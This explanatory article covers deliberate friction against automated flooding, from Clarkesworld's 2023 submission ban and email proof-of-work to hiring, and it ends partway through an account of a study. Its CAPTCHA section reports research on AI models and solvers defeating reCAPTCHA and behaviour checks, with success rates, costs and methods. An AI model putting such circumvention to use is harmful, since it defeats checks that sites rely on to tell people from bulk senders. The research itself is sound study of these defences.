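# Deliberate human friction as a defence against automated flooding

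## How a cost per submission limits volume

Deliberate human friction is a way of protecting an institution from more submissions than its staff can examine. The institution makes submitting harder again on purpose by requiring a fee, a solved puzzle, an interview, a signature or a visit in person. Interest in the method has grown since late 2022 because AI chatbots such as ChatGPT now write applications, lawsuits, research papers and public comments in minutes, while the number of people who must read them has barely grown. Computer scientists proposed the idea in the early 1990s to fight junk email, and by 2004 they had found most of its weak points.

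### Clarkesworld, February 2023

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* was one of the first institutions to face automated flooding. It pays 12 cents a word and takes stories from anyone. In an ordinary month it received about 1,100 stories, and its editor, Neil Clarke, caught around ten people plagiarising. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he banned about 100 people for plagiarised or machine-written stories. In February he banned more than 500. Clarke (2023) reported in *A Concerning Trend* that 38% of that month's submissions had ended in a ban. On 20 February more than 50 stories came in before noon, and he closed the magazine to submissions.

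Black Gate's roundup of press coverage, *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*, reports that the magazine received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month before it closed submissions. It had banned about 500 people, which suggests that most of them sent one story each, though the count would be less reliable if some used several names. Clarke blamed videos and websites that promoted AI writing as easy money. *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers, Writers* (Burke, 2024) reports that monthly submissions at *Asimov's Science Fiction* also rose, from about 700 to 1,088. According to Locus' *Year-in-Review* (2024), at least 294 of the 1,149 stories *Asimov's* received in December 2023 were AI-generated.

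A submission to these magazines took a writer several days of work, which kept the number of submissions low enough to read, although nobody had planned it that way. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* says the old system "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume". That limit disappeared when producing a submission was no longer difficult.

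Burke, a novelist who sells stories to both *Clarkesworld* and *Asimov's*, observed in 2024 that literary magazines had mostly escaped the flood of automated submissions if they charged about $3 per submission, opened only for short periods or accepted only paper manuscripts. This suggests that the fee helped, but it may not be the whole explanation. Clarke had noticed in 2023 that people selling "write for money" schemes steered their audience towards magazines that were always open and paid well, so they might have left out a low-paying magazine even if it charged no fee.

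Clarke refused to charge a submission fee. He expected scammers to pay with stolen credit cards, and he knew that science fiction writers believe money should flow towards the author. He also worried about the effect on new writers and writers abroad. The journalist Jason Sanford told Burke that fees and postal submission would shut out many authors in developing countries, people on low incomes and some disabled writers. When *Clarkesworld* reopened in March 2023, its submission form was nearly the same as before, with a box for authors to tick declaring that no AI had helped with the story. Behind the form, Clarke had built an automated check that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which he reads himself.

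The extra work therefore fell on the editor. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* and an earlier post on the same blog, Clarke (2026) describes this work as substantial, but he accepts it to keep submissions open. The separate queue has helped the magazine cope with surges much worse than the one that closed it, but it has not reduced the number of people trying. The magazine counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than the year before, and the number of stories that Clarke suspected of AI help without being sure rose by about the same amount. The early waves had come mostly from outside the United States and were wholly generated text. By 2025, the suspicious stories were more often partly generated, and the United States had become the largest source.

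### Flooding and the steps against it

Flooding here means a rise in the number or length of submissions, made easy by automation, that strains the institution receiving them. A benefits office with spare staff is not flooded when more eligible people apply. The scarce resource is review capacity, the time qualified people have to examine submissions properly.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which collects 84 suspected cases from public administration, distinguishes surges in the number of requests from surges in their complexity, and notes that limiting how often people may submit does little about complexity. A fee per submission has the same weakness, because someone who uses AI to stretch a complaint from two pages to thirty still pays the fee only once.

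Friction is the time, money, effort or exposure that submitting something requires of a person. An added step is friction that an institution deliberately introduces or restores to limit flooding. The main kinds differ in what they require from the sender and in whether they require it again for each item.

| Added step | What the sender gives up | How the cost grows with volume |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Computing time, or a moment of human attention | Once per item |
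| Fee | Money | Once per item |
| Personal time, such as a live interview | Minutes or hours | Once per item, and nobody can sit two interviews at once |
| Presence | Travel and attendance at a set place | Once per visit |
| Identity check | Privacy, and the trouble of producing documents | Mostly once per person |
| Signed liability | Exposure to a penalty if the statement is false | With each false item, provided that somebody checks |
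| Submission cap | Everything beyond a fixed number of items in a period | Nothing up to the limit, after which no payment helps |

An identity check alone is a weak deterrent, since a person who has passed it can keep submitting. It helps enforce bans and submission caps, because a banned sender can't return under a new name. Signed liability is an example of a human-attested step, in which an identified person vouches for a submission and is held responsible if it is false.

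### When a submission is worth sending

The reasoning behind all of these steps fits in one line. A person submits when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth and c is the cost of preparing and sending the item. Schmitz and colleagues cite a long line of economic work for this model, and they add that individuals often depart from it, out of stigma or because the procedure defeats them, while whole populations follow it fairly well. Small changes in c can matter a good deal. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems to the city, they note, reports rose by 33%.

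A bulk sender, meaning one person or organisation that makes very many submissions, can use AI to produce applications at almost no cost. If a prize, grant or payment is worth 500 euros and each application has a 0.1% chance of success, each is worth 0.50 euros on average, and ten thousand are worth 5,000 euros. An honest applicant's 20% chance is worth 100 euros. If the institution adds a step that takes five minutes, and a person's time costs 20 euros an hour, the step costs 1.67 euros per submission. The bulk sender then loses an average of 1.17 euros on each one and stops, while the honest applicant still comes out about 98 euros ahead on average. Any cost between 0.50 and 100 euros would deter the bulk sender but not the honest applicant, so the institution has a lot of room for error.

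The figures are close to *Clarkesworld*'s, where a 4,000-word story earns $480. But according to Clarke, the people who flooded the magazine had no chance of acceptance, rather than a 0.1% chance, and submitted anyway because someone had told them it would work. The p in the rule is therefore the chance the sender believes he has. A $3 fee can still deter such a person by making him question the advice, but an institution can't calculate the necessary price from its own acceptance rate.

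It also matters whether the friction takes applicants' time or their money. Taking five minutes from each of 1,000 honest applicants uses up 83 hours and benefits nobody, whereas charging each of them 1.67 euros gives the institution 1,670 euros to spend on reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Levels of Friction* that some frictions are "load bearing" because a system depends on them as a price or a signal, and that where such a friction has to exist, it should transfer value instead of destroying it. Even a small fee, though, is an obstacle to an applicant who has no bank card.

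The separation breaks down when each item is worth more to the bulk sender. If the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 1%, an item is worth 5 euros, enough to cover the step three times. If the chance stays at 0.1% but the prize rises to 50,000 euros, an item is worth 50 euros. Better AI raises the chance, because a convincing application is more likely to succeed than an obvious fake. The bulk sender may also find a cheaper way to complete the step. He can hire someone to do it for him, and at any wage below 6 euros an hour, the five minutes cost less than the item's original value of 0.50 euros. If a program can pass the step, the cost falls to nearly nothing.

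A mass of single filers, people who each make one or a few submissions in their own name, is even harder to stop. Suppose 10,000 people each have a claim with a 5% chance at the same 500 euros, which makes each claim worth 25 euros on average. When drafting took three hours, or 60 euros' worth of time, they did not file. Now a chatbot drafts the claim in ten minutes, and they all do. The five-minute step stops none of them, because each person completes it only once and still gains about 20 euros. To deter them, the step would have to take more than an hour, so that filing used more time than the claim is worth. That would also turn away people whose claims are sound but small.

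These filers may be doing nothing wrong. Some had good claims all along but were put off by the paperwork. The effort of writing used to keep out both weak cases and badly educated claimants, and an equally burdensome new requirement will do the same. The number of bans at *Clarkesworld* in February 2023 makes its flood look much more like the work of many individual filers than of a few bulk senders, which helps explain why Clarke saw little use in the usual remedies.

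### Postage for email

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor began thinking about junk mail after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. Their 1992 paper, *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, sought to "restrain, but not prohibit" access to a person's inbox. They rejected postage because a fee on every note between friends would discourage people from using email. Instead, they proposed requiring the sender's computer to perform a computation for each message.

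Dwork and Naor's scheme relies on what they call a pricing function, a calculation that is moderately hard to do, easy to check, and takes no less work per message when many are done at once. One of their examples is finding a square root modulo a large prime number. For a prime of 1,024 bits, this takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one. The sender's computer combines the message, the time and the recipient's address, shortens the result to a fixed length and applies the function to it. The recipient's mail program checks the answer and discards the message if it is wrong or out of date. Because the address is part of the input, a mailing to a million people requires a million separate calculations. Dwork and Naor suggested settings at which a calculation would take ten seconds and a check a hundredth of a second.

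They also saw that requiring the same calculation for every message would burden people sending welcome mail. Users could therefore keep a list of frequent correspondents whose messages came through without it. For wanted bulk mail, such as a conference announcement, a central authority would hold a secret shortcut to the calculation and charge a fee for its use.

Adam Back arrived at a similar idea without knowing of theirs. He proposed Hashcash in May 1997 and described it in detail in *Hashcash* (2002). The sender's computer tries random numbers until a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of bits, produces a string that begins with a set number of zeros. Each further zero doubles the expected number of tries, while checking the result takes only one. No authority holds a secret, so anyone can run the system. Hashcash's method is the usual form of proof of work,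 a small computation that a sender's machine must complete before a message or request is accepted. According to MIT Technology Review's *a better way to squelch spam* (2004), a stamp that required 23 zeros, or about eight million tries, took a computer of the time about 15 seconds.

Microsoft took up the idea in a research project called Penny Black, named after the Victorian stamp that moved the cost of a letter from the recipient to the sender. The Los Angeles Times, in *Microsoft Wants Spammers to Pay a Price* (2004), described a requirement of about ten seconds of computing per message, though Microsoft had not announced a product. Howell (2026), in *Generative AI Spam Clogs the Paths to Justice*, instead recalls Penny Black as a charge of pennies, refunded if the recipient accepted the message, and proposes a similar charge on AI-generated legal filings. A refund works well for email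 because recipients accept nearly all honest messages, but it works less well where honest submissions often fail. The applicant with a 20% chance of success would forfeit 80% of the charge on average, compared with 99.9% for the bulk sender.

The computing version failed because of the arithmetic. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton set out to find how long the puzzle would have to take. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, then worked out the spammer's side of the calculation in two ways.

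Their first calculation treats the spammer as a business. A machine costs about a dollar a day to run, and they assume he wants another dollar a day in profit from it. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, he must send 40,000 messages a day to earn those two dollars, and a puzzle of about two seconds would keep him below that number. But spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and the price could return to that level if puzzles made spam scarce. Mortgage advertisers could still profit at that price, because about one message in 33,000 led to a sale, so they would spend $33 per customer, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents the spammer needs to send only 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to stop him.

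The other calculation assumes that the spammer steals the computing power. Viruses already gave spammers control of other people's machines, and Laurie and Clayton assumed a spammer controlled one million of them. Bringing spam down to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

An average of sixty messages a day fits under either limit, but some people send far more. Laurie and Clayton examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Allowing for the fact that people switch on a computer shortly before they write, they found that the 43-second puzzle would have hindered 5% of legitimate senders and the 346-second puzzle 13%. The scheme needed a wide gap between what honest people could bear and what spammers could. In the 500-euro example the gap is a factor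 of 200. Laurie and Clayton's business calculation found a factor of eight after allowing for spammers' faster machines, and a factor of four if the machines were stolen.

Dwork's view of the result is a little uncertain. A commentator on CircleID, an internet industry site, reported that she agreed hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable for email. But in a later mailing-list post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton remembers her as positive about its prospects when they debated on stage in the summer of 2004.

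Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accepted the arithmetic but disputed the assumption that every sender must do the same amount of work. Mail from IP addresses that had never sent any before made up about 30% of the total, and more than 95% of it was spam or otherwise malicious. They therefore proposed requiring a lot of work from new senders and very little from known ones. In the simpler of their two models, a new address spends 350 seconds of computing time per message. After 14 messages with no sign of spam, the requirement drops to 10 seconds, but one message flagged as spam returns it to 350. An address that sends 525 clean messages in its first week spends about 19 seconds on each, on average.

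Reputation pricing does widen the gap between spammers and honest senders, but it depends mostly on the spam filter. Liu and Camp assume a filter that catches 98% or 99% of spam and wrongly flags about 1% of honest mail. A computer sending 75 honest messages a day would then have a slightly more than even chance of a false flag on any given day, and each false flag would return it to the amount of work required of strangers. Newcomers also have to do the most work, and they are the people Clarke was trying to protect when he turned down a fee. Reputation pricing needs a stable identity to attach the reputation to, which a first-time applicant, litigant or author doesn't have.

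Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defence against AI crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk to train or supply language models. Anubis, free software that the developer Xe Iaso released that January, makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the page loads. Several open-source projects installed it after crawlers overloaded their servers. Laurie and Clayton's objection still applies, because a company that runs crawlers has far more computing power than a reader with an old phone.

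### Judging an added step

Evaluating an added step starts with whether volume fell and whether the step caused the fall. At Burke's fee-charging magazines, something else, such as lower pay, could easily explain why there were few submissions. A fall in volume is also not enough, because a step that deters good and bad submissions in equal proportion gives reviewers less to read without raising the average quality.

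Friction also burdens honest people, and the average is a poor guide to how much. In Laurie and Clayton's analysis, the average sender would never have noticed the puzzle, and the objection to it was based on the 5% or 13% who would.

An added step works only while passing it costs the bulk sender more than a submission is worth to him. AI makes many steps cheaper to pass, and it raises the value of many submissions by making them more likely to succeed.

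## CAPTCHAs on websites

A CAPTCHA is an online test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Website operators require one before actions that a bulk sender might repeat thousands of times, such as opening an account, posting a comment or trying a stolen password. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) cites a count in which over a quarter of the million most popular websites used CAPTCHAs, and 94% of those showed visual puzzles.

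Like proof of work, a CAPTCHA requires something from the sender for each item, but it requires human attention instead of computing time. This seems to fix the weakness that made email postage fail, because a spammer who takes over a million computers gains a lot of computing time but no human attention. A CAPTCHA fails if programs can solve it or if people will solve it for bulk senders at a low price. By 2026, both were true of most puzzles.

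### From distorted words to hand gestures

The first CAPTCHAs appeared in the late 1990s, according to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, and many showed distorted text because the text-reading software of the time struggled with warped letters. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to a 2003 paper by Luis von Ahn and three colleagues, who proposed basing security on hard problems in AI. Such a test stops working when somebody solves the problem, so designers have had to keep finding new problems.

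After Google bought the reCAPTCHA service in 2009, it developed a test that asks people to pick out traffic lights, motorcycles or bicycles from a grid of street photographs. Ng Chong, who runs a computing centre at the United Nations University, told Live Science that Google was betting that recognising objects in messy photographs was "still a uniquely human skill". By 2016 researchers had software that solved the grids about 70% of the time. In 2024 software used by Andreas Plesner and his colleagues at ETH Zurich solved them every time.

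By then the puzzle was no longer the main test. In 2014 Google had introduced a version that begins with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". When a visitor clicks the box, Google's system scores them on their browser's characteristics, cookies and browsing history. A visitor with a good score passes at once, and anyone else gets an image grid. A later version, reCAPTCHA v3, has no box and gives each visitor a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very probably human). Each site's operator chooses the lowest score to accept, and visitors who score below it may still get a puzzle. Cloudflare's Turnstile and several other services also rely mostly on background signals, such as whether the request comes from a genuine device and whether its internet address has sent automated traffic before.

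This resembles the reputation pricing that Liu and Camp proposed for email, and here too newcomers pay the most.

In June 2026, Google was reported to be testing a new kind of CAPTCHA. InternetUA's *Google представили нову "капчу"* (2026) described a check that asks visitors to wave at their camera, and reported Google's assurance that it leaves the microphone off and deletes the video afterwards. According to Google's documentation, quoted in McNeal's *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (2026), the system analyses "one or more videos of a user's hand" making gestures and extracts "hand landmark data" to judge whether the user is real. James's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (2026) reported that the system maps 21 points on the hand and that testers had already beaten it with a stock photo.

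Google lets people who can't make the gesture use visual and audio puzzles instead, which is necessary for anyone with a hand impairment or no camera. A program can also choose these older puzzles, so even a better gesture check would be only as strong as the puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb make the same criticism of reCAPTCHA v3. A program with a suspicious score gets an image grid, and programs are now good at solving image grids.

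### Solving reCAPTCHA on a laptop

Sivakorn and Gottlieb, two independent researchers, ran an automated solver on 500 reCAPTCHA sessions. The solver used two free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop and passed 463 sessions (92.6%). Each session started in a new browser with no Google account or history, so that Google's system would always demand a puzzle. The sessions covered Google's demonstration page, other demonstration sites and live login pages. The researchers give only one combined rate, so the rate on the login pages alone could be lower.

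The models were much less accurate on single puzzles. On 1,000 puzzles that the researchers had collected and labelled, they got 58% right when the puzzle showed nine separate photographs and 43.5% when it showed one photograph cut into sixteen squares. The session rate is higher mainly because reCAPTCHA keeps offering new puzzles after a mistake. A successful session took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds, while most failed sessions reached the researchers' limit of 20 puzzles. Google also appears to mark more leniently than the researchers did. For instance, it may accept a square that shows only a motorcycle's rider, because many people would click it.

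In one test, Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial AI model, solved 95.5% of 200 nine-photograph puzzles and 50.5% of 200 sixteen-square ones, with written instructions and no code for the solving itself. It took an average of 38 seconds on the first kind and 84 seconds on the second, while a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes. In a small trial on Google's live demonstration page, every failure was a timeout. Google could therefore stop this solver by shortening the time limit, but faster models would beat the new limit, and it would also hurt slower people.

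### Why the solve rates disagree

In other tests from 2025 and 2026, the best AI models had success rates between about 40% and 90%. The results varied because the tests used different puzzles, models and software for operating them, allowed different numbers of attempts, and did not all check behaviour as well as answers.

How well a CAPTCHA resists AI models depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to seven model configurations, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On eleven types, mostly recognition tasks, the models' average success rate on the first attempt was above 40%. The researchers counted these types as broken, because a 40% chance of success on one attempt becomes 78% over three independent attempts. On six other types, the average stayed below 20%.

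These six types require counting, keeping things in order or clicking an exact spot. The models often explained the task correctly but failed to carry it out. In one puzzle, GPT-5 described how to follow a path to its end, then clicked more than 700 pixels away. In another, it added up the dice and answered 92 when the total was 69.

Wang and colleagues then used these weaknesses to make an easy puzzle harder for AI models. The solver originally had to pick the square containing a certain animal, but now had to click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell to zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still managed 23.3%. They argue that people would find the new version natural, but they report no test with people.

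Some of the six hard types soon stopped being hard. For *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 4,000 test puzzles of 20 types and gave them to two people and to models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares first-attempt success on the six types.

| Task | GPT-5, Wang and colleagues | Best of the three commercial models, Zhang and colleagues | People, Zhang and colleagues |
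|---|---|---|---|
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 81.5% (GPT-5.4) | 97.5% |
| Mark the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% (GPT-5.4) | 100% |
| Turn an object to match a picture | 0% | 70.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 100% |
| Click the largest region | 20% | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 97.5% |
| Select every square containing an object | 30% | 12.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 73.5% |
| Add up the dice | 0% | 22.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 83.0% |

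The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different puzzles of the same types, and Wang and colleagues had only about 20 of each type. The fall from 30% to 12.5% on selecting squares suggests that the newer puzzles of that type are harder. Even so, three of the six types went from nearly impossible to mostly solvable for the models within a year. The two types the models did worst on in 2026 were also the two that people did worst on.

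Altering the puzzles regularly may not stop automated solvers for long. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, built a solver that learns from each puzzle it encounters. It correctly classified 85.4% of previously unseen reCAPTCHA images. They then simulated a year in which the operator changed its images every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered each time.

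The software that operates a model can matter as much as the model. Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 225 puzzles of 20 types, became well known in 2025 because people solved 93.3% of them and the best AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. In September 2026, a small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on their own puzzles solved 51.0%. In October, *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.8% using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were all old models by then. The same three models solved only 20% to 25% with ordinary browser software, so better software alone roughly doubled their scores. Because one score came from a small model and the other from old ones, neither is good evidence of how well the puzzles would resist a leading model from late 2026.

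Behaviour checks produce the largest gap between studies. In HLL (June 2026), Song and colleagues tested eight models on puzzles in a simulated browser. For eight puzzle types, they also ran a version that accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags looked like those of someone solving the puzzle. With these checks, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and GPT-5.4's from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45.0%.

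Four months later the same checks gave much weaker protection. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, tested newer models on nine behaviour-checked puzzle types from HLL. With the researchers' own software, GPT-5.5 reached 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.6%, against 46.7% for GPT-5.4 and 34.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 still reached 66.7% with an existing agent program, so most of its lead over the June results did not depend on the new software. The checks still stopped GPT-5.5 in 13 of 90 tasks with the existing program, when it gave the right answer but failed because of how it had moved.

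HLL's checks are simpler than those of a real service, which can also use an IP address's history and the visitor's cookies. Plesner told Live Science that during his team's research, an address that solved many puzzles was given harder ones or blocked. This tracking may be the part of a modern CAPTCHA that protects a site best. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's 500 sessions are few compared with a real attack, so their result doesn't show how well Google would handle half a million.

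The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the tests included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models by December 2026, so the published rates probably understate what a bulk sender can now do.

### The price of a solved puzzle

The usual defence of CAPTCHAs is that they can be solvable and still work, as long as solving one costs the sender more than a submission is worth. By that standard, the price of solving a CAPTCHA matters much more than the pass rate.

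People have sold CAPTCHA solutions for years. A service passes the puzzle from a bulk sender's program to a paid worker, who solves it and sends back the answer. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier measurements of these services, which cost 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle, got 80% to 90% right at the first attempt, and took from a few seconds to some tens of seconds per solution. They add that commercial services have begun to mix AI with human labour. The table compares these figures with the costs of AI solvers.

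| Who or what solves the puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Right at the first attempt | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at a solving service | 0.5–2 cents | 80–90% | Wang and colleagues |
| Free models on a laptop | A little electricity | 58% and 43.5% on reCAPTCHA's two kinds | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |
| Halligan, a solver that uses GPT-4o | 2.4 cents | 60.7% across 26 types | Salman and Bicakci |
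| Oedipus, a solver that uses GPT-4 or Gemini | 3–13 cents | 63.5% on reasoning puzzles | Salman and Bicakci |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 and 27 cents | 95.5% and 50.5% on reCAPTCHA's two kinds | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |

Apart from the free models, every AI solver in the table costs more than a person, which limits what an operator can gain by designing puzzles against AI. According to Wang and colleagues, each successful solve with GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents on the broken puzzle types and ten to a hundred times more on the six hard ones. They concluded that the hard types were unattractive to attack on a large scale. But their model of the attacker leaves out human help. A bulk sender who finds a puzzle too expensive for GPT-5 can pay a worker instead, and a worker who earns $2 an hour and needs 15 seconds costs 0.8 cents. As long as ordinary people can solve a puzzle quickly, the price of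 solving it can't rise far above that.

Whether a cent or two per CAPTCHA is enough to deter a sender depends on what the sender stands to gain. That price would have ruined the email spammers of 2004, who charged about 0.005 cents per message. The same is probably true of junk comments and other abuse that earns tiny amounts per item. It makes almost no difference to the bulk sender in the earlier example, who expects 5,000 euros from ten thousand applications and would pay at most about 200 euros in all for the CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA also does nothing to stop a mass of people who each file once, since each of them is human.

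Free models lower the price further, though by less than the 92.6% success rate might suggest. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's successful sessions averaged 81 seconds and the failed ones 282 seconds, so a laptop running one session at a time would pass about 830 a day. Human workers would charge between $4 and $17 for the same number of solutions, so the saving is small for anyone who already used a solving service. The larger change is that people who would never have bought solutions or written a program can now ask an AI assistant to do the job.

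It is harder to tell how much abuse CAPTCHAs prevent, because the studies here measure pass rates and none compares the number of fake accounts on a site with and without the test. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, estimates that bots produce over half of all internet traffic. Sivakorn and Gottlieb repeat the figure, but it doesn't show how many of those bots a CAPTCHA would stop. According to Chong, sites keep the puzzles because they are familiar, easy to install and fairly cheap for the operator.

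### What the test costs everyone else

If a CAPTCHA takes an honest visitor 15 seconds and that person's time is worth 20 euros an hour, solving it costs them about 8 euro cents, roughly four to sixteen times what a bulk sender pays a worker to solve the same puzzle. A million such visitors would lose more than 4,000 hours in total.

People also fail some CAPTCHAs. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the two human participants solved 94.1% of the puzzles at the first attempt. On a grid task that asks for every matching picture, they solved only 65.5%, and GPT-5.4 solved 64.0% of the same puzzles. The participants knew they were being tested and had a full-sized screen, so an impatient visitor on a phone would probably do worse.

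Retries help both people and programs solve CAPTCHAs. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained for these puzzles solved 70.5% on the first attempt and 86.0% within five. Limiting everyone to one attempt would keep out more programs, but on the grid task it would also turn away a third of people.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb write that even simple CAPTCHA puzzles stop a significant share of legitimate users from finishing what they came to do. Their source is Cloudflare's 2023 announcement of its own replacement for CAPTCHAs, so the claim comes from a company promoting its own product.

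Live Science notes that CAPTCHAs can discriminate against disabled people, particularly those with visual disabilities, and cites a 2022 conference paper. The designs that currently resist AI best would probably make this worse. Clicking an animal's eye to within 15 pixels is hard for someone with poor eyesight or a tremor, and Sun and colleagues warn that crowded images and precise movements may burden legitimate users disproportionately. An audio alternative helps some disabled users, but it also gives programs another way to pass the test.

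Scoring behaviour spares most visitors the puzzle, but it requires information about them. According to earlier research that Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe, a visitor's reputation with reCAPTCHA included the age of their Google account, their browsing history and how they had done on previous CAPTCHAs. Signed-in users with a good record could skip the images. Someone who stays signed out and deletes their cookies looks much like the fresh browsers in the 500 sessions, which got a puzzle every time. People who protect their privacy therefore have to solve more puzzles, although a program in the same position got through 92.6% of the time.

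Checks on the user's device exclude fewer people, but exclude them more completely. McNeal reports that in spring 2026 Google began to require a recent version of its Play Services software for reCAPTCHA on Android phones. Most owners already had it, but the change is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS or another version of Android without Google's software, many of whom chose it to avoid being tracked.

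## Hiring: extra interviews and meetings in person

A puzzle that someone will solve for a cent or two can't protect a job vacancy, because the salary is worth far more to an applicant. Employers have instead added steps that take more of an applicant's time, most often another interview.

### More applications for each job

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a UK body whose members recruit graduates, has counted applications since 1991. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports that the ISE's average for 2025 was 140 applications per graduate vacancy, the highest so far, compared with 38 two decades earlier. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) puts the average at 141 in 2026, up from 86 in 2023.

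AI explains only part of the rise. Tyler, ISE's head of insights, also points to a weak job market, simpler application forms and lower academic requirements. Still, 22% of employers received more applications in 2025 while offering the same number of jobs.

Application numbers are higher on Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an average advert there drew about 254 applicants and that applications per recruiter had risen by 412%, though this figure also rises when companies employ fewer recruiters. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, described tools costing about $20 that apply for jobs automatically. At that price, a tool that sends 1,000 applications costs about two cents per application.

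Most of these applicants are real people. In a survey of students that ISE published, 66% of those applying for 101 to 200 roles used AI to write CVs and cover letters, compared with 40% of those applying for fewer than 20. Someone who applies for 150 jobs may still send each employer only one application, so each employer receives many applications from people who have applied to it only once.

Other applicants are not who they claim to be. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) reports that the US Justice Department announced indictments that January over a scheme to place North Koreans in remote IT jobs at American companies. The research firm Gartner forecast that about one applicant in four could be fake by 2028. According to UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, 91% of recruiters in one Greenhouse survey had spotted deception by candidates, but people exaggerated on their CVs long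 before AI.

### The Markup's vacancy

The Markup, a US newsroom that investigates technology, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours when it advertised for an engineer. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) describes reading all of them himself. Different applicants shared phone numbers and email addresses, which suggests that bulk senders submitted some of the applications. Several CVs described work that hardly fitted the stated employer but matched The Markup's advert almost perfectly. One applicant claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

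The form had a question about why applicants wanted to work at The Markup. Many answers followed the same four-sentence pattern, combining its "About" page with the job advert. Losowsky hadn't banned AI, but he learned nothing about the applicants from these answers.

Losowsky interviewed one suspicious candidate by video because a professional contact had confirmed the man's past job and highly recommended him. The candidate said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, where it was "cold all the time", but it was 82°F (28°C) there that day. Losowsky sent a screenshot to his contact, who replied that this was not the former employee he had recommended.

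The Markup took its job advert off ZipRecruiter, Glassdoor and Indeed less than a day after posting it and looked for candidates through its own outreach. Few suspicious applications arrived after that, and it drew up a strong shortlist and hired an engineer. Some of the fall may have happened anyway, since the first day probably brings the most applications. *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop*, by a technical manager, reports the same warning signs in every search he had run over the previous year.

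### Why a tailored letter used to help

Employers once learned something from a tailored answer even if it contained no useful facts. The economist Michael Spence explained why in a 1973 model of signalling. A signal is an action that reveals a quality others can't see, and it works when the action is easier for people who have the quality than for those who lack it.

Suppose a tailored letter raises anyone's chance of getting a 500-euro job from 5% to 10%, a gain worth 25 euros. A suitable applicant knows the subject and writes the letter in half an hour, which is worth 10 euros at 20 euros an hour. An unsuitable applicant needs two hours, worth 40 euros, to write an equally convincing one. Only the suitable applicant gains by writing it, so the employer can infer ability from the letter. If a chatbot writes either letter for a euro, both applicants send one and the employer can't tell them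 apart. A flat fee would not restore this information, because both applicants would pay the same.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, a website where clients post one-off digital tasks and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They compared applications submitted before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

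To measure tailoring, the researchers had an AI model, Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the writer understood its goal, and counted double. The other four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. If a proposal was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker, the researchers set its five job-specific scores to zero. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18. In a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

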